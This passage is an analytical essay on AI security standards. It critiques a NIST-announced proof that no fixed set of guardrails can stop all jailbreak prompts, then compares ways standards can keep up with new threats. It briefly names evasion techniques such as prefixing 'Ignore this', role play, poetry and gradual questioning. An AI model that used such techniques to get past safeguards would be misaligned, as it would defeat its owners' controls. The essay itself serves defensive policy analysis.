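The strongest argument against relying on fixed documents comes from within NIST. On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails is "universally robust" against prompts designed to get around them. A guardrail is any rule, filter or monitor meant to stop an AI system from doing something its owner has forbidden. The underlying paper is *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) by Vassilev, lead author of the attack catalogue. The journal version appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* on 14 May 2026.

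The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that any consistent, finite set of rules capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Adding those statements as new rules still leaves others unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs.

The proof treats guardrails as a checker, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and answers 1 only if the statement is true and the proof is one it can verify. The owner's policy blocks a certain set of prompts. In the simpler case, prompts can be of any length and computing power is unlimited. The argument then goes as follows:

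1. The set of blocked prompts is infinite. Anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by putting a harmless request and "Ignore this" in front of it, so there is no longest one.
2. Choose a large number, n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs this blocked prompt is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
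3. Write a program that tries every blocked prompt with every possible proof, shortest first, until the checker confirms the statement for one of them. The program then outputs that prompt. It has to contain the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed amount of other code.
4. If n is large enough, this program is itself shorter than n bits. If it ever output a prompt, a short program would have produced something that the checker had just confirmed no short program could produce. A correct checker can therefore never confirm the statement for any blocked prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

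If n is one million, writing it takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has 10,020 bits, so it can't output a prompt that needs more than a million bits.

The proof shows that for any checker there are true statements about blocked prompts that it can't verify. Vassilev then concludes in a single sentence of the preprint that some prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow from the proof. The unverifiable statements are about the length of programs, and a filter can refuse a request for bomb-making instructions without knowing the shortest program that could print it. Under the paper's own definitions, the policy already blocks every prompt the proof uses.

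The broad claim also fails for a chatbot that refuses every prompt, because no prompt can get past that one guardrail. Such a chatbot is useless, so the claim has to be about systems that answer a wide range of questions in ordinary language. The proof, however, doesn't assume that the system is useful.

A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, and someone could in principle check them all. Vassilev replies that there aren't enough resources on Earth to do this. This practical argument is convincing, but it doesn't depend on Gödel.

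The paper also makes the practical argument that requests can be ambiguous. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and a filter has only the wording to distinguish them. Attackers can also use role play, poetry or a gradual series of questions to hide what they want. Together, these problems and the long record of defences that researchers have broken support NIST's conclusion better than the theorem does.

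NIST concludes that defenders should continually have red teams look for new harmful prompts before attackers find them, update the guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works, so each update can force them to start searching again. According to NIST, Vassilev aims to make that search take more resources than attackers have.

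Baseline requirements can still help. An assistant that has no way to send email can't leak a document by email, whatever prompt it receives. Quick recovery also depends on measures that the European baseline already describes, such as keeping a good copy of the system to restore. If anything, NIST's advice is a reason to change that provision from a "should" to a "shall". The proof doesn't specify how often to update, so it can't settle whether a yearly edition is too slow. A fixed document can also require a company to keep testing and updating.

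### Four ways to keep up

Standards writers have tried several ways to keep their advice current, and each costs the people who have to follow it something different.

| Method | Example | Main advantage | Cost to those who comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly editions | NIST's attack catalogue | Everyone can cite the same dated text | They have to revise tests and references for each edition |
| Living documents, which editors change at any time | The W3C's draft Threat Modeling Guide | New threats can go in within days | They may not know which version applies to them |
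| Short voluntary practices | The US agencies' guidance on control incidents | Quick to write and slow to date | They have to work out the details themselves |
| A fixed process with an open list of threats | ISO/IEC 42001 | No revision needed when a threat appears | They have to find the threats, and may still fail an audit |

NIST has not kept a yearly pace with either update to its catalogue, yet ETSI's European Standard still cited an edition that NIST had replaced. If NIST did publish a new edition every year, a reference to the catalogue could become outdated while a standard was still being developed.

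A living document avoids the wait but can change while people are using it. The W3C group's definition of harm changed within six days, which did little damage because nobody had to follow the draft. But if a purchasing contract requires a supplier to meet "the latest version", a similar change could commit the supplier to work it never priced. Dated snapshots would solve most of this problem but bring back some of the delay.

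Short practices last longer because they leave out the details most likely to change. The ten practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) are in a brief document marked "Ver 1.0", and the agencies expect new technical solutions to change how organisations carry them out. But a company that wants to comply has to work out the missing details itself, including how to rate an incident's severity. Large developers can do that work more easily than small ones.

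Standards last longest when they specify a process and don't specify the threats. For its drone work, the GuardAI project used ISO/IEC 5259-1, a standard on data quality, but had to choose its own tests. It discarded images with too much motion blur, checked each batch of labels by hand, and obscured faces and number plates. Because the standard leaves these choices to its users, better cameras won't make it obsolete, but another company could accept much worse images and still claim to have followed it.

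*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) calls this weakness a "methodology void". The EU's AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 all expect organisations to assess risks, but don't prescribe how. Madhavan and colleagues recorded the same gap as "under-defined processes", and they recommend more specific, mandatory controls. Filling in every detail would improve a document's score in their audit, but the document would then need revision much sooner.

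*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for standards that are measurable and that also keep up with changing threats. It is hard for a single document to do both, because measurement needs something fixed to measure against.

Standards bodies could keep pace with new attacks by publishing two linked documents. The standard would contain the duties that change slowly, such as limiting permissions, keeping a clean copy of the system and giving outsiders a way to report flaws. A separate, dated list would name the attacks to test for, and companies would have a set period to move to each new edition.

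If the European baseline automatically required tests for every attack in NIST's newest edition, staff at a US agency could add to European companies' duties without a European vote. A committee could avoid this by approving each edition before it took effect, but it would have to act quickly. With a six-month grace period, a hospital using NIST's January 2024 edition could have required its suppliers to test for indirect prompt injection from July 2024, 17 months before ETSI adopted its standard.
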